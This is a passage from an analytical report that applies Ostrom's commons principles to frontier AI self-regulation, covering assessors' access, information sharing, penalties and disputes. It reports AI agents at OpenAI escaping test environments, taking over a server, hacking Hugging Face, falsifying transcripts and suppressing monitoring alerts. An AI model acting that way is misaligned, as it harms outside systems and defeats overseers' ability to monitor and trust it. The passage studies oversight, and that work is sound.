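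Outsiders can at least use public documents to score companies against their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero.

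A company that discloses nothing about how it protects its model weights scores zero on this rubric, whether its security is excellent or nonexistent. The study therefore measures whether outsiders can check a company's promise, not whether the company kept it. Being able to check is close to what Ostrom's villagers needed.

The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, is broader. A panel of outside experts grades companies on public documents and answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and five other companies, including Meta and xAI, were in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. The grades depend on the panel's judgement of good practice, so they are less useful than Wang's scores for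 checking whether a company kept its promises. Both the Index and Wang's scores also reward disclosure, so a careless company can score well by writing good documents.

### What Forum members tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum's members have a private channel as well. In March 2025 they all signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

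- Vulnerabilities, such as *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to gain access to a model without permission.
- Capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or to act autonomously in dangerous ways.

Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. Lawyers helped draft the terms so that sharing would not breach antitrust law or give away intellectual property.

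It is hard to tell how much the Frontier Model Forum's members share with each other. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that these had supported their efforts to make models safer. It gave no numbers and named no company. Some of this secrecy is justified because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish how many warnings each member sent without describing any of them, which would show whether one or two firms do most of the sharing.

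The Forum's public accounts of the agreement mention no check on whether a member shares what it knows. The agreement is voluntary and deals mainly with dangers that members face in common. A company has little to lose by reporting a jailbreak in a rival's model, but it has a good deal to lose by reporting that it nearly lost control of its own, and the published terms include no way to detect that it kept quiet.

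The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates voluntary sharing from *incident reporting*, in which a company formally notifies a government after an event that meets a set definition. It argues that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or lawsuits, so near-misses usually belong in the voluntary channel.

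That is a reasonable way to encourage candour, but it means that only the companies that caused the near-misses, and whichever rivals they choose to tell, know about them. The Forum plans to let other frontier developers join the sharing, which would help xAI, for example, hear of a vulnerability sooner but wouldn't make anyone more likely to admit a mistake.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

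The clearest case of users of the commons monitoring one another came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI published its findings on 27 August and called the exercise the first of its kind.

According to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the two companies' evaluations of each other's models, Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be about as well behaved as its own models, but had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It found that most of the models, except o3, had some tendency to flatter users. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following instructions in the right order of priority, and that they often declined to answer when they might be wrong.

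Competitors make good inspectors in some ways because they know what to look for and have a motive to find it. The same motive could tempt them to exaggerate, but both developers knew they were about to publish results on each other's models.

The exercise covered only released models, though, which any paying customer could already use. Anthropic's tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched by the time the results came out. Testing a finished model also reveals little about how its developer trained it or guards its weights. Relations between the two companies were strained, and that same month Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of its terms of service. This kind of monitoring depends on the developer's goodwill, whereas Törbel's herdsmen could count an owner's cows without it.

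### Outsiders who need an invitation

Government institutes and non-profit evaluators avoid the problem of rivals inspecting rivals. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported. OpenAI has a similar voluntary agreement with the UK's institute.

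Such tests can find problems that the developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute, by then renamed CAISI, found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws harmless. They then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. This work was useful, but it tested a product and did not check whether the company kept its promises.

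METR has come closest to surveying the shared resource. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot, run from mid-February to mid-March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to assess the risk that AI agents used inside developers might escape control. Because a single team examined the same danger at four companies, it could make comparisons that no company could make alone.

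Outside that pilot, METR has reviewed some developers more than others. Its own list of work from October 2025 to early November 2026 has seven entries that review or test Anthropic's models, monitoring or risk reports, three that deal with OpenAI's, and none about any other single developer. The companies that invite inspection most often may well be among the more careful, so these reviews could give too favourable a picture of the industry.

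METR does not accept payment for its assessments. It is funded by donations, though companies give it access and computing credits, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its need for an invitation may threaten its independence more than money does. In a footnote to its report on the OpenAI incident, METR acknowledged that its staff had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The disclosure is unusually honest, and the worry is what one would expect of a monitor that the inspected company can decline to invite back.

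The Frontier Model Forum maintains that outside assessment can complement a company's internal safety processes but not replace them, because insiders know their systems better. Insiders do know more, but without an outside check, everyone else has only the company's word that those processes work.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. These *embedded assessors* work with unreleased models and internal records, so they could see much of what a system card leaves out.

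On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will study. The METR and Transluce terms in the last column come partly from Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

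| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and later its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope, which is narrower than it had proposed |
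| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo's publication terms are better than a simple veto for OpenAI would be. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learns from an employee only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can publish the refusal.

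The limits on talking to staff are tighter. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

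OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

That answers the charge that the programme is empty, but it doesn't make the access like an employee's. Mowshowitz similarly thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but that it has not kept Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The programme's critics include safety staff OpenAI had dismissed.

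A small calculation shows why access matters. In the version of the five-firm game where care pays if the others are careful, a firm needs to be more than 60 percent sure of its rivals. Suppose it starts at 50 percent, and an outside assessor examines the other four as a group. If a careful group would pass 90 percent of the time and a hasty one 60 percent, because the assessor sees mostly what the firms choose to show, then a pass raises the firm's estimate to

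0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

This is exactly the break-even point, so the assessment gives the firm no reason to prefer care. Rivals learn very little from an assessment that careless firms usually pass. If wider access cut the hasty group's chance of passing to 20 percent, a pass would raise the estimate to about 82 percent, and care would clearly be the better choice.

### Anthropic's three tiers

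Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI, at least with one assessor. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public, but it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices.

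Anthropic is setting up three tiers of assessors, with METR in the highest. Those in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started in the lowest tier by reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture.

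A separate METR review, begun before the pledge, shows that an outsider with good access can learn a lot about a developer, though little of it may reach the public. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster.

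Here METR was monitoring the resource. If models improve twice as fast, safety researchers have about half as long to prepare for a given ability. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about this several times.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of Anthropic's faster development would show other developers how to go faster.

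If the shared resource is time for safety work, there is a better reason than commercial secrecy to withhold details of what a monitor finds. Publishing them could show other developers how to advance faster, which would use up some of the time the monitor is trying to protect. Irrigation doesn't have this problem, because a farmer who reports that his neighbour took too much water doesn't teach others how to take more.

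The usual way to monitor developers without exposing sensitive material is to use a trusted intermediary. Apollo Research argues that an independent party can review the material and report only its conclusion. It adds that outside evaluators can build expertise across several developers, but only if such reviews become normal practice and are not confined to one cooperative company.

The Indian Express article *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion in the negotiations over embedded assessment would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The companies fear that assessors will carry secrets to rivals. An organisation as large as METR could get round such a rule by sending different people to each company, but those people might not be able to compare their findings.

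The assessors also have to be accountable to someone. Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own assessors and negotiate separate terms, so a rival that doubts a published conclusion can't see the evidence and has no say in who does the next assessment. The arrangement would be much closer to Ostrom's condition if all the leading developers appointed the assessors jointly and received the same conclusions.

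### How OpenAI found out about Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face tested whether anyone would notice a serious failure. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
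| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to an internal server that agents have taken over, and OpenAI shuts the server down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have attacked it. OpenAI asks whether it has been affected |
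| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login credentials, hears that it already has, and realises that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first and stopped it two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. But Hugging Face couldn't tell who was behind the attack. OpenAI, which had the records, took nine days from the start of the intrusion to make the connection. No rival, outside evaluator or government appears in the timeline.

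OpenAI's tools did raise alarms, so a lack of sensors was only part of the problem. Staff looked into both alerts before the attack, and an internal team had seen the message board in May. But the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

An embedded assessor might have put those signals together, especially one who could read messages between staff. Under the terms OpenAI announced in November, an assessor could have learned of them only from approved staff or approved records. No one can know whether that would have been enough. Still, the incident is a good argument for giving assessors the kind of access that OpenAI left out.

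OpenAI did call in outside investigators from METR afterwards. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six in total, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They could describe how the agents had cooperated and why many of them joined the attack. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, which is a problem for any monitor who relies on them.

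OpenAI set the scope of METR and Redwood's review, which left out the earlier incidents during training, the company's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how METR and Redwood wrote 91 pages on a few days in July, while the wider story came from OpenAI's own 37-page report. Outsiders therefore examined the agents' conduct much more closely than the company's. OpenAI is one of the users of the commons, and only OpenAI has given an account of why people there let a test continue on 27 June.

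ITPro reports that the Hugging Face affair set off a wave of similar admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. California's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents at OpenAI showed a loss of control. No court has tested that number yet, but if it is roughly right, the public heard about very few of the incidents at the time.

Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose warnings went only to members. The Forum's channel does not protect people outside the industry from a developer that is slow to notice or admit a breach. They depend on the developer's candour, their own defences, or a law that requires the developer to report breaches.

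### Verdict on principle 4

Frontier AI developers partly meet Ostrom's requirement that the users of a commons be monitored. OpenAI and Anthropic now let outsiders examine some of their internal work, and both have published findings that embarrassed them. The White House Accord's signatories have also agreed to independent assessments. But the Accord is voluntary, each company negotiates the scope of its own inspection, and the assessors do not answer to the other developers. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to Ostrom's condition that monitors be users themselves or answer to them, but it covered only models that were already on sale.

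Ostrom's requirement to monitor the resource is also partly met. Developers, government institutes and non-profits regularly test individual models for dangerous abilities, and METR has measured how fast one leading company is advancing. Nobody adds up the risk across the industry. METR's pilot with four developers was a start, but it covered one kind of danger for one month and did not include xAI or the leading Chinese developers.

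## Graduated sanctions: what a broken commitment costs

Ostrom's fifth principle is that users who break a rule should face penalties that start small and grow if the offence is serious or repeated. Other users, or officials accountable to them, should impose these penalties.

Penalties in lasting commons are often modest. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) gives examples from Ostrom's cases, such as extra work for someone who skipped his share of the maintenance, fixed fines, and a ban on using the resource for a season. A small first penalty reminds the offender of the rule and reassures his neighbours. It also keeps him in the group, where he keeps doing his share of the work and they can keep watching him.

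A heavy fine would reassure the neighbours too, but it can turn the offender against the rules. Beckenkamp and Ostmann found in a laboratory experiment that moderate penalties reduced overuse of a shared resource, but higher ones could increase it, possibly because participants thought them unfair.

Graduated penalties are not essential, since a few communities in Cox and colleagues' review lasted without them.

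### Promises, fines and both

Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. On his view, people keep agreements when a ruler can punish them for breaking them. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people could cooperate with promises alone, with fines they imposed on one another, or with both.

Each group had eight subjects. In every round, each subject divided tokens between a private market with a fixed return and a shared market whose return fell as the group put more in. In theory, self-interested subjects would each put 8 tokens into the shared market, or 64 in all. The group would have earned the most by putting in 36. Given the quadratic payoffs, 64 tokens would earn only about 40 percent of the extra profit available at 36.

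| What subjects could do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine one another | They put in even more than 64 tokens at first, so they earned less than the predicted 40 percent |
| Talk face to face between rounds | Earnings rose a great deal, though some subjects broke their promises |
| Pay a fee to fine someone, without talking | Overuse fell, but the fees and fines cost more than the group gained |
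| Talk, then choose their own system of fines | Groups that chose one earned about 90 percent of the best possible return, after fines |

Subjects who could fine each other but not talk mostly fined people who had taken too much, though a few fines looked like revenge by people who had been fined earlier. Groups that had agreed on their own fines rarely had to use them.

Later experiments cast doubt on how much the fines added. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, informal agreements worked well, but punishment by other subjects raised neither cooperation nor yields, with or without an agreement. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that talk also worked better than fines in a study Ostrom took part in, where participants steered figures around a screen to harvest tokens.

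It also matters who makes the rule. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis ran a similar experiment with people from ten Colombian villages who depended on local forests. In five villages the participants could talk. In the other five, the researchers announced a limit on harvesting and enforced it with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection and a private fine. The villagers under the researchers' limit harvested more than those who could talk.

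Frontier developers already talk to each other through the Forum, and the experiments suggest that this may achieve more than a schedule of fines would. But the subjects in the 1992 experiment saw the group's total after every round, so they knew at once if somebody had cheated. Developers often don't know when another developer has broken a commitment, and they have far more money at stake, so relying on promises alone is riskier for them.

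### The size of a deterrent

In the original five-firm example, a firm that rushed was 6 better off than one that took care, whatever the others did. Suppose the other firms detect a hasty firm with probability *p* and impose a penalty *s*. The hasty firm then expects to lose *p* × *s*, and care is the better choice if

*p* × *s* > 6

If the chance of detection is 25 percent, the penalty must exceed 24, more than twice the 10 that a firm gains from haste.

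| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 16 (as in the Colombian villages) | 96 |
| 25% | 24 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 75% | 8 |
| 90% | 6.7 |

Doubling the chance of detection halves the penalty needed to deter a violation. An industry that is unwilling to impose large penalties can therefore compensate by giving its assessors better access.

Mistaken accusations, by contrast, raise the penalty needed to deter haste. If the monitors wrongly accuse a careful firm 5 percent of the time, haste increases a firm's chance of being penalized by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed 30.

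Graduated penalties are a weaker deterrent for a firm that only weighs its gains against its penalties. Suppose the penalty is 4 for the first detected breach, 24 for the second and 60 for the third. A firm that always rushes and has a 25 percent chance of detection each year gets caught about once every four years, and gains 24 from rushing in that time. It is still 20 ahead after the second penalty and falls behind only at the third, so its best plan is to rush for about eight years and then comply. That is twice as long as ChatGPT has existed, so penalties that rise this slowly would be useless in AI. Developers would need to detect breaches within months, or start with a larger penalty when the danger is greater.

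Small penalties make more sense in the assurance game, in which a firm that rushes alone loses 4 even without a penalty. The main danger is that one breach makes the other firms lose confidence and rush too. A mild public penalty can prevent this by showing them that the group noticed the breach and that the offender has accepted the rule again.

### Why expulsion is hard to use

A club of companies has one obvious penalty, expulsion. But if the Frontier Model Forum expelled OpenAI, the Forum would lose OpenAI's fees and its warnings about new threats, while OpenAI could keep training models as before.

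Members would probably hesitate to expel a firm over a late report, and a firm that expected them to hesitate would take the threat less seriously. If they expelled only half of the offenders they caught, a 25 percent chance of detection would mean a 12.5 percent chance of punishment, and the offender's loss from expulsion would have to exceed 48 instead of 24. A single penalty also gives an offender no reason to stop at a small breach. If firms are expelled for either a late document or a dangerous release, a firm that is already late faces no further penalty for the release.

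Game theorists often assume a harsher response, the *grim trigger*, in which everyone stops cooperating for good after one breach. In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom (2009) reported that her team had found no community that used it. Users who organised themselves kept the rule in place and punished the person who broke it.

OpenAI's adjustment clause, which lets it relax its safeguards after a rival's careless release, resembles a milder version of the grim trigger. Relaxing safeguards does little to punish the rival, and the public bears the added risk.

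The villagers' penalties would be easier to adapt. A developer in breach could lend staff for shared safety testing, pay a fixed sum towards it, or accept extra inspections. For a serious or repeated breach, it could delay its next release, though antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can agree to impose on one another. Cutting the developer off from the Forum's warnings would be a poor choice because its models would become easier to attack.

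### What the arrangements provide

None of the joint arrangements has a published scale like this.

| Arrangement | What happens to a company in breach |
|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its mandates include no power to punish. The four founders and the two companies that joined later all still belonged in June 2026 |
| Seoul commitments | The text is voluntary and sets no penalty |
| Safety frameworks | The company decides for itself |
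| White House Accord | Reviewers report problems to a committee of the company's own board, which must see that they are fixed |
| Paris call | The declaration is non-binding |

The White House Accord comes closest to providing for a response to a broken commitment. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page document calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. It is not legally enforceable, though its measures could become law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

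An independent director who reads a bad audit can cause trouble for a chief executive. But the committee answers to the company, and press accounts of the Accord mention no duty to tell the other signatories. A company that ignored its auditor would therefore face no penalty from its rivals under the Accord, even if its own board objected strongly.

The Paris call drew the usual complaint that voluntary promises need enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents, but that it would never work without teeth and regulators to follow up. Ostrom's cases partly support him. They show that a rule needs a response when someone breaks it, but in many of them it was neighbours who responded, and the penalty was light.

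### Missing frameworks and late documents

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Some had published nothing by then, and xAI had published only a draft. It said it would finish within about three months, missed that deadline too, and published a full version in August.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, a brief account of the model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google defended the delay by saying that the first release had been experimental.

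These were minor breaches, if they were breaches at all, and a small first penalty suits an offence like a late document. The other signatories could have published a joint reminder or asked for a new date. Instead, the criticism came from journalists, campaigners and politicians. xAI signed the White House Accord a year later on the same terms as everyone else, so it apparently wasn't excluded for being late.

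### The response to the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion into Hugging Face was far more serious. It may not have broken any joint rule, since the Accord's promise to stop models from hacking other systems came two months later, but it still brought consequences from several sources.

| Who acted | Consequence for OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Other developers | None that they announced |
| OpenAI itself | Training pauses, tighter security, outside assessors and a shelved model |
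| Customers and investors | No visible loss of revenue or value |
| Federal government | A Senate inquiry |
| State governments | Demands for information, a subpoena and a lawsuit |

OpenAI's own measures were substantial. They included the two-week pause in August and the delay to its largest training run. After another agent escaped its test environment in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on work with its most capable models. ITPro reported that it also decided not to release its next Astra model, which had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. The response to the second escape was heavier than the response to the first, as it would be under Ostrom's graduated sanctions. OpenAI deserves some credit for penalising itself, but it chose the penalty and can choose when it ends, so others who share the commons would still want to set the next one.

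The outside assessors are harder to classify. OpenAI announced them on 16 November, the day California sued, but its chief executive had promised them in September. ITPro attributes the move to political pressure, while OpenAI linked it to the Accord. OpenAI probably acted voluntarily, knowing that it might otherwise be compelled to.

Rivals seem to have done nothing to OpenAI, even though they know how to punish one another. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in 2025, and members of the Forum work together against companies that copy their models, but in those cases they were protecting their own property. They may also have stayed silent over Hugging Face because of their own records. OpenAI maintains that every major laboratory has encountered the same problem, and a company that expects to be the next offender has little reason to demand a penalty.

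The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's award says that many people will punish those who take advantage of others, even at their own expense. But the evidence comes from individuals, and a company's managers have to justify the expense to shareholders.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, but Axios reported that its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. The states went further. Several attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and California served a subpoena in October.

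### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about this, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

The suit claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that the company's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community or a large number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state's demands include court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500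 against each defendant for each violation proved at trial.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out his company for a problem common to the industry. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

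The fines could be trivial or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If the court instead treated every user who saw a misleading safety claim as a separate violation, a million users would bring the total to $2.5 billion per defendant. The court orders may matter more in any case. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) notes that they would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

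The complaint also gives a rough idea of how often outsiders hear about a loss of control. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If those figures are right, the public knew of about a third. At that detection rate, the penalty in the five-firm example would have to exceed about 18. The true rate may well be lower, because both numbers come from OpenAI and leave out any incidents it missed. The company reported in October that some of its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

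The state is relying partly on what OpenAI told it, so other developers may conclude that they should disclose less. A good scale of penalties would make the penalty for reporting a breach lower than the expected penalty for hiding it. Suppose the penalty for a concealed breach is 40 and monitors find it 25 percent of the time, so a firm that hides one expects to lose 10. If the penalty for a self-reported breach is 8, the firm does better by reporting, and the penalty still exceeds the 6 it gained from the breach. This works only for breaches the firm knows about, but OpenAI knew about the more than 80 incidents it disclosed to investigators.

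The suit responds to some of the worst conduct alleged against a developer and might make OpenAI safer, but it is a poor substitute for the graduated sanctions in Ostrom's fifth principle. It came four months after the intrusion, its outcome could range from a small fine to a court-ordered overhaul, and the people who will decide it neither use the commons nor answer to those who do.

### Whether reputation is penalty enough

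Defenders of self-regulation can argue that formal penalties are unnecessary because customers, investors and staff already punish careless companies. A developer that sells software to banks and hospitals has a lot to lose if its models become known for breaking into other people's systems. OpenAI's willingness to delay its products after the intrusion is some evidence for this.

In late September, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. A report in mid-August had put it at more than $40 billion. Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $400,000 every three minutes.

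Investors were no more pessimistic about the sector after California sued. Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose 17 percent in one day before losing momentum, and that small investors on the trading site Stocktwits were still "bullish" about OpenAI a week after the suit. I give the Stocktwits finding little weight because the site measures enthusiasm among people who like to trade shares.

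The intrusion may still have cost OpenAI money. The company launched a much stronger model in September, and its revenue might have grown even faster with a clean record. Barnett and King could measure how chemical accidents affected share prices because the companies were listed, but OpenAI was still private in July. The figures do rule out a loss large enough to show up against the company's growth. The intrusion may even have helped its business, since an agent that can break into a well-defended system is impressive as well as alarming.

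Another reason reputation is a weak deterrent is that a scandal damages other firms too. If five firms share a total loss of 20 equally, the offender loses only 4, less than the 6 it gained by rushing. The other four lose 16 between them and would be better off with a penalty that fell on the offender alone.

Employees could probably hurt a developer more than customers can, because few people know how to train a frontier model. But employees would have to leave in large numbers, often giving up shares that are rising in value, and find an employer they consider more careful. A single resignation embarrasses a fast-growing company but is unlikely to change what it does.

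### Verdict on principle 5

Frontier AI self-regulation lacks graduated sanctions. No joint arrangement has a published scale of penalties, and no developer is known to have received even a mild penalty from the others for breaking a safety commitment. OpenAI's pauses grew with the seriousness of the problem, but a company that punishes itself gives its rivals little assurance that it will do so again. State action is heavier and slower, and it comes from outside the group.

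This is a bigger gap than the lack of heavy fines. The experiments suggest that agreements and mild penalties could do much to make developers keep their commitments, provided they can see one another's conduct. Developers have not even tried issuing a public notice when a member's safety report is late, though it would cost almost nothing.

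## Conflict resolution: who decides whether a rule was broken

Before anyone can penalise a developer, someone has to decide whether it broke a rule. Ostrom's sixth principle is that the users of a commons, and the officials who work for them, can settle their disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.

People who share a commons need a way to decide whether a rule was broken, because even a simple rule can be read in several ways. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom gives the example of a rule requiring every irrigator to send one person for one day to help clean the canals. One farmer might send a small child, another might go home after four hours, and another might clean only the stretch beside his own field. Each could claim to have obeyed. Some of these farmers are dodging the work and others have made an honest mistake, and neighbours who can't tell which may stop turning up themselves.

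### The water court of Valencia

Farmers who irrigate the plain around Valencia, in Spain, take disputes over whether a rule was broken to a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas. For centuries it has met on Thursday mornings outside the Apostles' Door of the city's cathedral. The judges are the elected heads of the canals, who farm there themselves. The presiding officer questions the parties and anyone else who may have relevant information, and the court decides immediately. There are no lawyers, and many people watch. The head of the canal where the dispute arose takes no part in the decision. The court applies that canal's own rules, which may differ from its neighbours'.

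A farmer waits about a week for the court's answer, which matters when his crop is drying out. The court decides what happened and what the rule required before it considers any fine. A farmer who honestly misread the rule mainly needs to know what it means, and everyone else on the canal learns this from the ruling too. Because interpreting a rule is separate from setting a penalty, AI developers could have a body that interpreted their rules even if they never agreed on penalties.

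### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out, so it was "activating the associated safeguards".

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards. The Preparedness Framework called for protection against *misalignment* in models with high cyber risk. Misalignment covers a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said in a story that Fortune (2026) published on 10 February that OpenAI did not appear to have put this protection in place before release.

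OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model has high cyber risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had tried to clarify this in the safety report it released with the model.

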